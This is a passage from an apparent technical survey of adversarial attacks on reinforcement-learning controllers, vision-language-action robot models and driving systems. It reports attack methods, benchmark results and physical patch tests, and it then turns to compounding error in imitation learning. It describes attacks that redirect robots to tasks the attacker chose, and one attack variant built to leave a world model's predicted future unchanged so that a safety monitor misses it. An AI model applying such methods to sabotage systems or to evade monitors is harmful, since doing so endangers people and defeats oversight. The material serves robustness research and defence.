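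PA-AD has a smaller learning problem to solve, but it needs the victim's gradients. Neither attack is certain to find the worst case in practice, because the learning algorithm may settle on a poor strategy. On Atari, SA-RL hardly learned to attack when given the same number of training steps as PA-AD. It left one Pong agent with a score of 20 out of 21, while PA-AD reduced that agent's score to −21, the lowest possible.

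The Atari results also give a fairly direct measure of what planning adds, because they include Huang and colleagues' attack, which uses gradients like PA-AD but always pushes the agent away from its preferred action. At the same budget, this simpler attack reduced that Pong agent's score to −10. In RoadRunner, it lowered a score of 46,278 to 17,012, whereas PA-AD lowered it to 0. In Seaquest, however, a version of the simpler attack with a better optimiser reduced the score to 2,337, about the same as PA-AD's 2,304.

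Planning matters less once the budget is large enough for a simple attack to do all the damage possible. The Pong comparison used a budget of 0.0002. In the 2020 tests, a step-by-step attack with a budget of 1/255, about twenty times as large, reduced a Pong agent's score to −21 and a Freeway agent's to zero.

### Six attacks on the same policies

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* gives the returns of undefended PPO policies under all six attacks. Within each row, every attack uses the same budget.

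| Task (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

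Random noise reduces the return by about 1% on Walker2d and Ant, so testing only with noise would make these policies look very robust. On Walker2d, MAD reduces the return by 3% and PA-AD reduces it by 93%. On Ant, MAD reduces the return by 67%, but PA-AD does much more damage, lowering it to −3,107.

How much damage planning adds varies widely by environment. The loss under the stronger planned attack is 28 times the loss under MAD on Walker2d, about 2.3 times on Hopper and Ant, and 1.3 times on HalfCheetah. The Walker2d ratio is so large because MAD does little damage there, perhaps because that policy can tolerate large changes in its actions if they come in a harmless pattern.

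Robust Sarsa does more damage than MAD on three of the four tasks, while MAD does slightly more on HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa's extra damage over MAD is 83% of PA-AD's on Walker2d, but only 14% on Ant. A plausible explanation is that the robots fail in different ways. A Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, so an attacker needs little more than the ability to recognise one very damaging action. Ant earns reward for moving forward, and if it stops, it loses little more than the reward it would have earned. To push the return far below zero, the attacker must keep the robot moving the wrong way for hundreds of steps, which takes a coordinated series of false readings.

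The ranking of the two planned attacks also varies. SA-RL does more damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while PA-AD does more on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, PA-AD even does less damage than Robust Sarsa. But Sun and colleagues, who used different trained policies, found that PA-AD was the strongest attack on Hopper, reducing the return to 160, compared with 636 for SA-RL.

### Why the largest change of action is not the most harmful

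MAD measures how far the action moves, but not in which direction. In the earlier one-dimensional system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with the policy $u_t = -k(x_t + \delta_t)$, reading errors of $+d$ and $-d$ both change the action by $kd$, so MAD scores them equally. If it picks the sign at random at each step, the errors partly cancel, like independent noise. With $k = 0.25$, the state then typically strays $0.80d$ from the target, while an attacker who always picks the same sign drives it $5d$ away.

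With $k = 2$, the most harmful pattern instead changes sign at every step, which drives the state up to $10d$ from the target, compared with a typical $3.33d$. In all these cases, the errors change the action by the same amount at each step, but how they combine depends on the closed loop.

Even the state's immediate displacement can be a misleading guide to later damage. In the two-by-two example of transient growth, displacing the second component by 0.5 makes the first component grow to about 9.7 within ten steps, whereas a larger displacement, of 1 in the first component, only shrinks.

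Robust Sarsa's critic would account for this kind of delayed growth, but the attack can still fail to find a plan that needs several false readings. Suppose a robot works three steps away from a staircase. At each step, an attacker can either make it pause, which loses it 2 points, or make it take a step toward the stairs. If the readings were accurate from then on, the robot would walk back after one step and lose 1 point. Robust Sarsa therefore chooses the pause every time, and the robot loses 60 points in 30 steps. A planned attack causes a smaller loss at first, but it moves the robot to the stairs in three steps and makes it fall, which might lose it 100 points.

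We can describe this difference exactly in terms of *policy iteration*, a standard method for solving an MDP. It computes the long-run value of each action under the current strategy, switches to the actions with the highest values, and repeats. Robust Sarsa amounts to the first round, starting from an adversary who always reports the truth. With an exact critic, this round can never help the victim. MAD has no such guarantee, since the action that differs most from the policy's choice could be a better one. Further rounds of policy iteration would recompute the values with the attack in place, and the steps toward the stairs would then start to look worthwhile.

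### A weakness without a neural network

Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two weaknesses behind these failures. One is in the neural network, whose outputs can jump after a tiny change in the input. The other is intrinsic to the policy and would remain even if the network were perfectly smooth. They demonstrate the second with the small grid from the previous section, where the policy is a lookup table and the adversary still repeatedly sends the agent into a trap.

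Near a trap, the correct move in one cell may lead into the trap from an adjacent cell. The adversary, which the researchers found by solving its MDP, exploits this. Each visit to a trap costs 1 point and does not end the episode, so the agent's undiscounted total score falls without limit.

Most wrong moves only delay the agent, and an attack designed only to change the action does not distinguish these from moves that lead into a trap. To steer the agent into a trap, the adversary has to know where the traps are and which sequence of false positions leads there. Making the policy less sensitive to its input would not remove this weakness, because neighbouring cells require different moves. The agent needs another strategy, such as taking a route with more room around the traps or remembering its earlier readings.

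### An attack from recorded demonstrations

So far, the attackers have had the victim's gradients or the chance to run it many times. Fan and colleagues assumed neither in their 2026 attack on controllers that must respect safety limits. Their attacker uses the three models described earlier, learned from 20 safe recordings and a matching task environment: a substitute policy $\hat\pi$, a model $\hat f$ of the next observation, and a danger score $\hat c$. At each step, the attack looks for the perturbation

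$$\delta_t = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \hat c\Big(\hat f\big(o_t, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ is the true observation. The score comes from a network that learns to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for observations from the substitute policy while it is still learning. It never receives any examples labelled as unsafe. The attack looks only one step ahead, so it is not a planned attack in the full sense, but unlike MAD it has an estimate of which outcomes are bad.

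Fan and colleagues tested an attack that plans ahead on four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving simulator, with three budgets each. They measured the safety cost, which is essentially the number of steps that break a limit on speed or position. At the largest budget, the attack raised the safety cost from 0.1 to 257, out of a possible 300, for a car that had to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions and less in the other three. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than two attacks that could use the victim's own critics.

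The return often did not reflect the damage. In one drone task, the return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the budget increased, while the safety cost rose from 9 to 256. The total safety cost can also understate the damage. In another drone task, larger budgets made the drone break its limit in a larger share of steps, but they also ended episodes early, which reduced the total cost.

The attack can also use recordings of a different policy for the same task. When Fan and colleagues tried this, the median cost was 1.03 times that with the victim's own recordings. They did not test transfer to a different task or to a machine that moves differently.

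The new attack was also tested on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. With a budget of 0.1, it drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with 10 of 25 for two versions of MAD that used the same substitute policy. The robot never left the track under random noise of the same size or without an attack. When the attacker could use the victim's real gradients, both the new attack and MAD drove the robot off the track in all five runs. The danger score therefore seems to matter most when the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the policy, though five runs are too few to detect a modest difference.

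### How realistic are these attacks?

All of these attackers can change the policy's input directly. Wu and colleagues describe access to the observation channel, or the ability to infer it, as a standard assumption in this literature. A planned attack usually also needs the true state at every step, so the attacker must intercept the readings, compute new ones and deliver them in time for the next action. On the wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues changed the 130 numbers that the policy received after another network had compressed the camera image. Doing this requires compromising a computer on or connected to the robot, which is a different problem from fooling the camera with a physical object.

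Some of the budgets allow only changes too small for an ordinary digital image to store. A pixel in an 8-bit image can take 256 levels, so a budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one level. Huang and colleagues note that even their perturbations of 0.001 disappear when the image is converted to 8 bits. Such attacks show how sensitive the network is, but an attacker could carry them out only after the software had converted the image to more precise numbers.

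A small budget is meant to keep the attack hidden, but a perturbation's size is only a rough guide to how noticeable it is. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some defences can clean up perturbations even when the budget is large. An attacker could instead make a larger change that still looks plausible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an overly strong attack can make a task effectively unsolvable. A low return then doesn't show whether a policy is fragile or robust, because no policy could do well.

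A planned attack is a pessimistic test for engineers worried about faulty sensors rather than sabotage, because a real sensor is very unlikely to produce the sequence of errors that makes Ant run backward. But the small losses under random noise are too optimistic a guide, because real sensors can also have offsets and drift. None of the six attacks in the table represents a constant offset.

Learned attacks also fall short of a true worst case. If $V_\nu$ is the victim's expected return under adversary $\nu$, then for any particular attack $\hat\nu$ within the budget,

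$$\min_{\nu} V_\nu \;\le\; V_{\hat\nu} .$$

The return under the strongest attack found so far is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. A low return proves that the policy is fragile, but a fragile policy can still get a high return if the attack is weak. On Hopper, a tester who used only PA-AD would have reported a return of 823, more than ten times the 79 that SA-RL found.

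The measured damage also depends on how many adversaries the tester tries. Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran Robust Sarsa and SA-RL with many settings, testing some policies against hundreds of adversaries, and reported the lowest return for each policy. With the same budget, a tester who trains only one adversary may find that the same policy looks much more robust.

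## What happens to robots and vehicles that act on camera images?

The attacks in the previous section mostly changed lists of joint angles and speeds, or the screens of simple games. Many newer robots work mainly from camera images, which a person can change without access to the robot's computer, for example by putting an object on the table.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. It usually builds on a network pretrained on images and text. Many VLAs output a short "chunk" of movements before processing the next image. A *world-action model* (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change. Some WAMs predict the future scene and derive the actions from it, while others use prediction only during training.

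### A perturbation that fits the recordings can fail on the robot

Tests on recorded frames can rank attacks in the wrong order. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want a robot to do a different task from the one its user requested, such as turning on a stove instead of putting cream cheese in a bowl. The attacker knows the model's weights and adds the same perturbation to every camera image.

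The usual method fits this perturbation to recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task, so that the robot's actions on the recorded frames match the recorded actions. But the perturbed robot soon reaches positions that are not in the recordings, where the recorded actions may be wrong. The new method, TRACO, runs the robot under the current perturbation and checks what the model would do for the attacker's task in the states the robot reached. It then adjusts the perturbation and repeats.

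In one scene, three perturbations fitted to recordings matched the target actions on the recorded frames more closely than TRACO's did. But when the robot ran, it strayed further from the target path under all three than under TRACO's, and only TRACO's succeeded.

The larger tests showed the same pattern as the single scene, which would be weak evidence on its own. They covered five VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and each pixel could change by at most 8/255. Perturbations fitted to recordings made the robot complete the attacker's task in 46.9% of runs, while TRACO did so in 85.2%. On object layouts that the attacker had not used, the figures were 43.2% and 75.9%. Random noise of the same size almost never had this effect.

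Outdated target actions explain only part of the gap. For one model, recomputing the targets for the states the robot reached raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.4%. Concentrating on the point where the robot got stuck, while preserving its correct actions before that, raised it further to 89.2%. An average over frames hides such points, because a robot that fails to grasp an object can't place it, however accurate its placing movements are.

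The error in single actions is still informative if the tester measures it on the right frames. Ye and colleagues also compared fixed and recomputed targets for the perturbations on frames from attacked runs. Recomputing the targets lowered the action error by 30%, with reductions in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. The frames also had to be recent. When the attacker reused states from earlier rounds of the search, the success rate fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, which is worse than with the original recordings.

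TRACO's advantage was much smaller for patches covering about 3.5% of the image. It succeeded in 53.5% of runs, compared with 46.6% for patches fitted to recordings, and it did slightly worse on one of the five models.

### Small shifts at every replanning step

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested three WAMs on 40 LIBERO tasks and on 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 runs per task. The attack budget was again about 8/255. Each time the robot replans, the attacker queries the model to find a change to the image that shifts the next actions as far as possible. This is a step-by-step attack, like MAD and unlike SA-RL and PA-AD. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

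| Model | LIBERO, no attack | LIBERO, random noise | LIBERO, attack | RoboTwin, no attack | RoboTwin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions only | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Predicts future and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Predicts future first, then actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

On the two models that Li and colleagues tested with random noise, the noise alone caused almost three quarters of the loss, although they attribute the failures to targeted attacks rather than arbitrary image corruption. Random noise barely affected the simulated Walker2d, but these WAMs also seem fragile to ordinary image corruption, which a robot can encounter without an attacker.

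In a typical failure, the robot first reaches toward the right area, but its movements then drift. It knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second object it needs. Across many runs, the shifts in the robot's actions persisted from one replanning step to the next and added up to a much larger total in failed runs than in successful ones.

This pattern fits a gradual build-up of error, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A running total of distances can only rise, and failed runs normally continue until the time limit, so totals are comparable only between runs of equal length. The measure also compares the actions with and without the perturbation at the same moment, so it shows how much error the attacker adds at each step, but not how much the closed loop amplifies that error afterward.

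A monitor might be able to use a WAM's predicted future as a safety check, stopping the robot if the prediction looks wrong. A second version of the attack is designed to leave the prediction unchanged. It was almost as damaging as the first on LIBERO, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% on the two models that predict the future. But in a direct comparison it reduced the change in the prediction by only about 7%, so it may not be much harder to detect.

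The simulator also pauses while the attacker searches. On one model, the search took 2.6 to 29 seconds per replanning step, depending on the number of queries. A real robot would not pause that long. Li and colleagues ran no hardware tests because they could not limit in advance what the attacked robot might do.

### When looking again helps the robot

Feedback can also undo an error. *VLCP* (2026) describes a pick-and-place system that looks at the scene again after each block of movements and can rewrite its own control program. It often recovers after closing its gripper without lifting the object, whereas a version that never looks again cannot recover. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a second model changes the robot's instruction as the scene changes, which works better than rewriting the instruction once at the start.

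*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a robot recovers after an attack ends. The researchers placed a patch covering about 5% of the image in both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs eight movements at a time, or 0.4 seconds of motion. With the patch always present, success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 91% to 9%. They then removed the patch partway through and let the robot continue with clean images and the same time remaining.

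For comparison, they gave the robot action errors as large as those the patch had caused. In one condition the errors pointed in a new random direction for each chunk, and in another they kept the same random direction throughout. A third condition used a patch with a random pattern. The table shows how often the robot still completed a long task, counting only runs that succeed without any disturbance.

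| When the disturbance ended | Attack patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the patch first clearly affected the actions | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

The robot usually corrected other errors as large as those from the attack patch, even when they pushed steadily in one direction for two seconds. The patch's errors were much harder to correct. This resembles the earlier examples in which errors in some directions do far more harm than equally large errors in others, but Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

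No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because time ran out, so some might have recovered with a longer limit. *VLCP* has the same limitation, since replanning gives the robot another attempt but no extra time.

A defence must therefore respond quickly. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the policy to act correctly despite such patches, and switched to it while the patch was still visible. On long tasks where recovery was possible, the robot succeeded in 47.4% of runs when they switched 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, 20.5% when they switched after two seconds, and 7.7% when they didn't switch. Even a perfectly accurate detector would therefore be of limited use if it took two seconds to detect the patch.

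A moving camera can also help protect against attacks, because a perturbation computed for one view may not work on the next. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested driving planners on recorded drives. Perturbations fitted to each frame led to a collision rate of 38.4%, compared with 13.6% for a single fixed patch. Part of this difference is probably because the patch can change only part of the image. A changing view is not reliable protection, however. TRACO's perturbations also stayed fixed for the whole run, but they still worked because the attacker had fitted them to the views the robot would encounter.

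### Patches and objects in front of real robots

The results so far come from simulations or recorded data, where the attacker edits the image directly. In a physical attack, an object has to cause the error through the camera, under real lighting and from changing angles.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied a patch that appears partway through a task. The attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames and must then choose a patch that stays the same until the end. When the attacker saw 30 frames, robots running OpenVLA in LIBERO simulations failed in 73% to 91% of runs, depending on the type of task. These figures include runs that would have failed without a patch.

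Feedback helped the robot correct errors in some of these simulations. An older type of patch caused only brief deviations, and the robot typically recovered from them. Tasks with short, tightly constrained movements were also harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the task ended.

For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues mounted a printed patch 18 centimetres wide in a robot arm's workspace, facing an overhead camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

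In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a surface pattern for a ball with a three-centimetre radius. They developed the pattern in simulation against two VLAs, RDT and Pi0, then printed the ball and tested it on a two-armed robot in five tasks. The table shows how often the real robots completed their tasks.

| Hardware test | Without the object | With the object |
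|---|---|---|
| Patch, OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% |
| Patch, OpenVLA, toy from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |
| Ball, RDT, average of five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Ball, Pi0, average of five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

It is unclear how much the special pattern contributed to these large drops. Any unfamiliar object might confuse these models, and neither study gives hardware results for a patch with a random pattern or for a plain ball. In simulation, Wu and colleagues found that a random patch alone reduced OpenVLA's success on long tasks from 54.2% to 24.2%, while an attack patch reduced it to 0.8%. A random patch affected OpenVLA-OFT much less, reducing its success from 91% to 80%.

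Ye and colleagues told a physical robot arm to pick up a toy bee, while a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch. The arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch fitted to recordings. If the patches only disrupted the arm's control, it would be unlikely to pick up the watch this often. With so few trials, though, the difference between the two patches could be chance.

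The ball did more harm when more cameras could see it. In simulations with uncluttered scenes, it lowered Pi0's success rate by 39.9 percentage points when all three cameras saw it and by 18.6 when only one did. A ball with a five-centimetre radius did less harm than one with a three-centimetre radius. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger ball often extending beyond the edge of the picture as the arms moved.

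### From the detector to the whole vehicle

Many driving studies measure only whether the software recognises objects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, puts patches on trucks in the driving simulator CARLA, takes pictures from several viewpoints and scores the object detector on those pictures. This is an open-loop test because the detector's mistakes never influence a vehicle.

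Corrupted perception doesn't always change how a car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests an attack on cars that share data from their laser scanners, first on recorded drives and then in the CARLA simulator, where the attacked car reacts to what it perceives. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane, the attacked car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second from a collision.

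In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured how camera errors affect the whole vehicle. They ran two driving systems, TransFuser and InterFuser, along a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA and disturbed only the cameras, leaving the laser scanner and other sensors accurate. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation. One disturbance simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser.

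| Blurred frames | TransFuser, score | TransFuser, average distance from lane centre | InterFuser, score | InterFuser, average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74.2 | 0.14 m |
| Every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |
| Every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26.1 | 0.10 m |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |

When every fourth frame was blurred, both cars kept to their lanes at least as well as they did without blur, presumably because the clear frames in between let them correct their steering. Their scores still fell sharply because of collisions, which later steering could not undo. Under the scoring rules, TransFuser's score of 18 corresponds to one collision with a pedestrian and two with other vehicles.

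The results for other disturbances were erratic. TransFuser scored 0.26 when strong electromagnetic interference affected every frame, a perfect 100 when it affected every fourth frame, and 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. All the tests used the same route, so the scores may depend heavily on what was in front of the car when an image was distorted. The tests show that camera errors alone can cause severe failures, but they cannot reliably rank the attacks.

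*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), a larger closed-loop study, tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two driving VLAs from NVIDIA that write out their reasoning when they plan a path. The study left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the written instruction with typing errors, scrambled words and random capital letters.

In 50 simulated drives, the model received a newly corrupted instruction each time it planned, without any search for especially harmful corruptions. The attack counted as successful if the car's position error stayed far enough above that of an undisturbed run for a sustained period. It succeeded in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. In open-loop tests on 195 recorded scenes, the success rates were only 33.6% and 11.5%, even though the attacker could try up to 100 corruptions per scene.

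Feedback may explain some of this difference, but the two tests define success differently. The open-loop test requires the planned path's error to rise by more than one metre. In the closed-loop test, a car that drives 1 km/h slower falls almost three metres behind in ten seconds, which may be harmless. Two undisturbed runs can also differ by chance, and subtracting one run's error does not remove that variation.

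With corrupted text, Alpamayo 1 departed from its normal path in 36 of the 50 drives but had only three or four more collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and in some cases it did so less often with corrupted text.

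## Why can a policy that barely reacts to reading errors still fail in use?

Training a robot policy on noisy readings makes it react less to each reading, so in an open-loop test it seems well protected against sensor errors. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Christopher Malili found that much of that protection disappears once the policy controls the robot, because the policy relies partly on the robot's pose, which the policy itself produces in use.

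### How the robot's pose reveals the object

Malili used two simulated tasks from robomimic, a collection of human demonstrations for robot arms. In Can, the arm moves a can, and in Square, it fits a nut over a peg. Each task had 200 demonstrations. Malili added independent random noise to the object's position in the training observations and left the recorded actions unchanged.

A human demonstrator sees the object and steers toward it. Within half a second, the gripper's position gives some indication of where the object is, and a policy can learn to use this. Malili calls the resulting estimate a *proprioceptive anchor*, after proprioception, the sensing of one's own body.

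Let $W$ be the object's true position along one axis. The reading is $Y = W + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$. The estimate from the pose is $m$, and its error has variance $V$. A policy can combine the two as

$$\hat W = m + \alpha\,(Y - m),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the reading. The error of $\hat W$ is $(1-\alpha)(m - W) + \alpha\varepsilon$. Because the two errors are independent, its average square is $(1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2 s^2$, which is smallest when

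$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}.$$

Malili tested two kinds of policy, a plain feed-forward network and a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. On Square, the diffusion policies acted as if the pose located the nut to within about 6.5 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of training noise, the formula gives $42/(42 + 144) = 0.23$. A 10-millimetre reading error then moves the policy's estimate by only 2.3 millimetres.

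The classical formula for regression with noisy inputs has the same form, but it takes $V$ from the data instead of from the trained policy. A linear model of the Square demonstrations locates the nut only to within about 30 millimetres, which gives a weight of 0.86. The measured weight was 0.23, so the network either gets a much more precise estimate from the pose or behaves as if it did. Some of this reliance on the pose comes from overfitting. When Malili trained the plain network on 200, 100 and 50 demonstrations, its weight on the reading fell from 0.60 to 0.50 and then 0.36.

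### Ten predictions

Malili measured the weight by shifting the object's position by 5 millimetres in recorded observations and comparing the change in the policy's action with that of a policy trained without noise. Malili set $V$ for each policy type, task and training run from one such measurement at 12 millimetres of training noise, then wrote down predictions for other noise levels before training the policies to test them.

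| Task | Policy | Training noise | Measured weight | Anchor formula | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | plain | 6 mm | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square | plain | 24 mm | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square | diffusion | 6 mm | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
| Square | diffusion | 24 mm | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Can | plain | 6 mm | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Can | plain | 24 mm | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
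| Can | diffusion | 6 mm | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can | diffusion | 9 mm | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can | diffusion | 18 mm | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
| Can | diffusion | 24 mm | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |

The anchor formula had a mean error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the classical formula. The comparison somewhat favors the anchor formula, because only it could use a measurement of the same kind of policy. Malili acknowledges that the tests were not designed to rule out other smooth curves through the calibration point.

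A policy could also have a low weight because it overestimates the noise and relies on the object's average position, but the measurements rule this out. With accurate readings, such a policy would misplace the object by 37% to 75% of its distance from the average. The measured range was 0.3% to 5.2%.

### Why the protection weakens in closed loop

In the demonstrations, the robot's pose reflects what a person saw, but in use it reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. Suppose every reading places the object 10 millimetres too far to the right, and the policy gives each reading a weight of 0.23. The first estimate shifts by 2.3 millimetres and the arm heads there. From the new pose, the policy infers that the object is slightly to the right, and the next reading pulls the estimate further. If the anchor equalled the previous estimate, the shift would reach 7.3 millimetres after five readings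 and 9.3 after ten.

Malili argues more generally that, until the gripper touches something, the policy can't tell a constant offset in its readings from a real displacement of the object. A policy that can find objects in new places must therefore follow the offset too, even if it barely reacts to any single reading.

To test this, Malili ran 24 noise-trained policies with constant offsets of 10 millimetres and recorded where the gripper began to close. Fifteen were competent enough, and had a low enough open-loop weight, for a useful comparison. All 15 reacted more strongly to the offset than expected from $\alpha$, although for one the difference could be chance. Eight met the criterion for following the offset fully, which required at least 80% of the response of a policy trained without noise. The other seven followed it only partly, so Malili's stricter prediction that all 15 would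 follow it fully was wrong.

A policy that only partly follows a reading error may not be protected from it, because it may also only partly follow the object's real movement. When Malili moved the real object by 10 millimetres and gave the plain networks accurate readings, their aim shifted almost as it had under the false offset. The three plain networks that only partly followed the offset also followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so some of those may have kept a little protection.

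Diffusion policies trained with more noise also did worse when their readings were accurate. On Can, their success rate was 100% without training noise, 88% at 6 millimetres, 65% at 12 and 22% at 24. This may be because a policy that reacts weakly to false readings also reacts weakly to real changes, like the low-gain controller in the earlier one-dimensional example. Malili used these results to predict success rates at two new noise levels from the measured $\alpha$. The predicted rates were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. But a curve based on training noise alone predicted them about equally well, so we can't conclude from this experiment that a low $\alpha$ causes the failures.

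The link between $\alpha$ and success was weak for the plain networks. Noise training even raised their success on Square by 17 to 30 percentage points when readings were noisy, but it gave the diffusion policies no such benefit. All these results come from simulation, with two training runs per setting and artificial noise added to a numerical object position. It is unknown whether the formula holds for policies that work from camera images.

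### Small errors on the demonstrations, large errors in use

Demonstrations mostly show what to do along the demonstrator's path. Once an error pushes the robot off that path, the policy has to act in states for which it has few examples, and it can make further mistakes. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell showed in a classic analysis, summarised in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026), that the expected loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. A longer episode has more chances for a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the remaining steps. But this analysis counts how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. When the action is continuous, such as a joint angle, a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so the count is not very informative.

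Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the growth can then be exponential. This can happen even if disturbances die out quickly both without any control and under the expert's control. They construct a family of tasks in which a learner can reduce its average error on the expert's states to about $\epsilon$. For any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, at least one of these tasks has an execution error of at least

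$$C \min\left\{1.05^H\,\epsilon,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit the policy's slope and curvature. Over 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of the construction's parameter, the first of their two state components evolves as

$$\text{system 1: } x_1' = 1.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1, \qquad \text{system 2: } x_1' = -0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1 .$$

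Both systems are stable without control. In system 1, $x_1$ would grow by 40% per step on its own, but it also pushes $x_2$ in the opposite direction, and $x_2$ then pulls $x_1$ back.

In the relevant demonstrations, $x_1$ is always zero, and both experts choose $u_1 = -0.6x_2$. The learner has to copy this action, which cancels the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. In system 1, that influence kept $x_1$ from growing. The expert compensates by reacting directly to $x_1$, but these demonstrations never show that reaction.

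Suppose the learner's action includes a response $a x_1$. The multiplier for $x_1$ is then $1.4 + a$ in system 1 and $-0.9 + a$ in system 2. System 1 is stable only if $a$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes an error grow by 15% per step in either system, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

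If $x_1$ stayed at zero, there would be nothing to amplify. The full construction therefore makes the learner copy a curved function elsewhere in the state space, which it cannot do perfectly from finitely many demonstrations. The remaining error pushes $x_1$ away from zero.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't experiment. A learner that knew the dynamics could reject every policy that makes the system unstable. The theorem also assumes that the policy varies smoothly with the state, has no memory, and uses no randomness that depends on the state. A policy with memory could watch how $x_1$ changes and work out which system it is controlling. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, even policies with memory cannot always avoid exponential error growth when they learn only from the expert's demonstrations.

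These worst-case results don't show that ordinary robot tasks contain such traps. But even in less contrived settings, accuracy on demonstrations predicts performance poorly. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on an unlimited supply of simulated demonstrations and changed only the scale of some inputs. The policies had almost the same error on the demonstrations but very different success rates. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that policies with higher training error often did better in closed loop, because the settings of the robot's low-level controller affect how far a wrong action moves the robot.

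Simchowitz and colleagues assume exact readings, so the errors they study come from imperfect learning, but a displacement caused by a false reading carries through the feedback loop in the same way.

### Copying how the expert reacts

The number $a$, which the demonstrations don't reveal, is the derivative of the expert's action with respect to $x_1$. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains the policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions.

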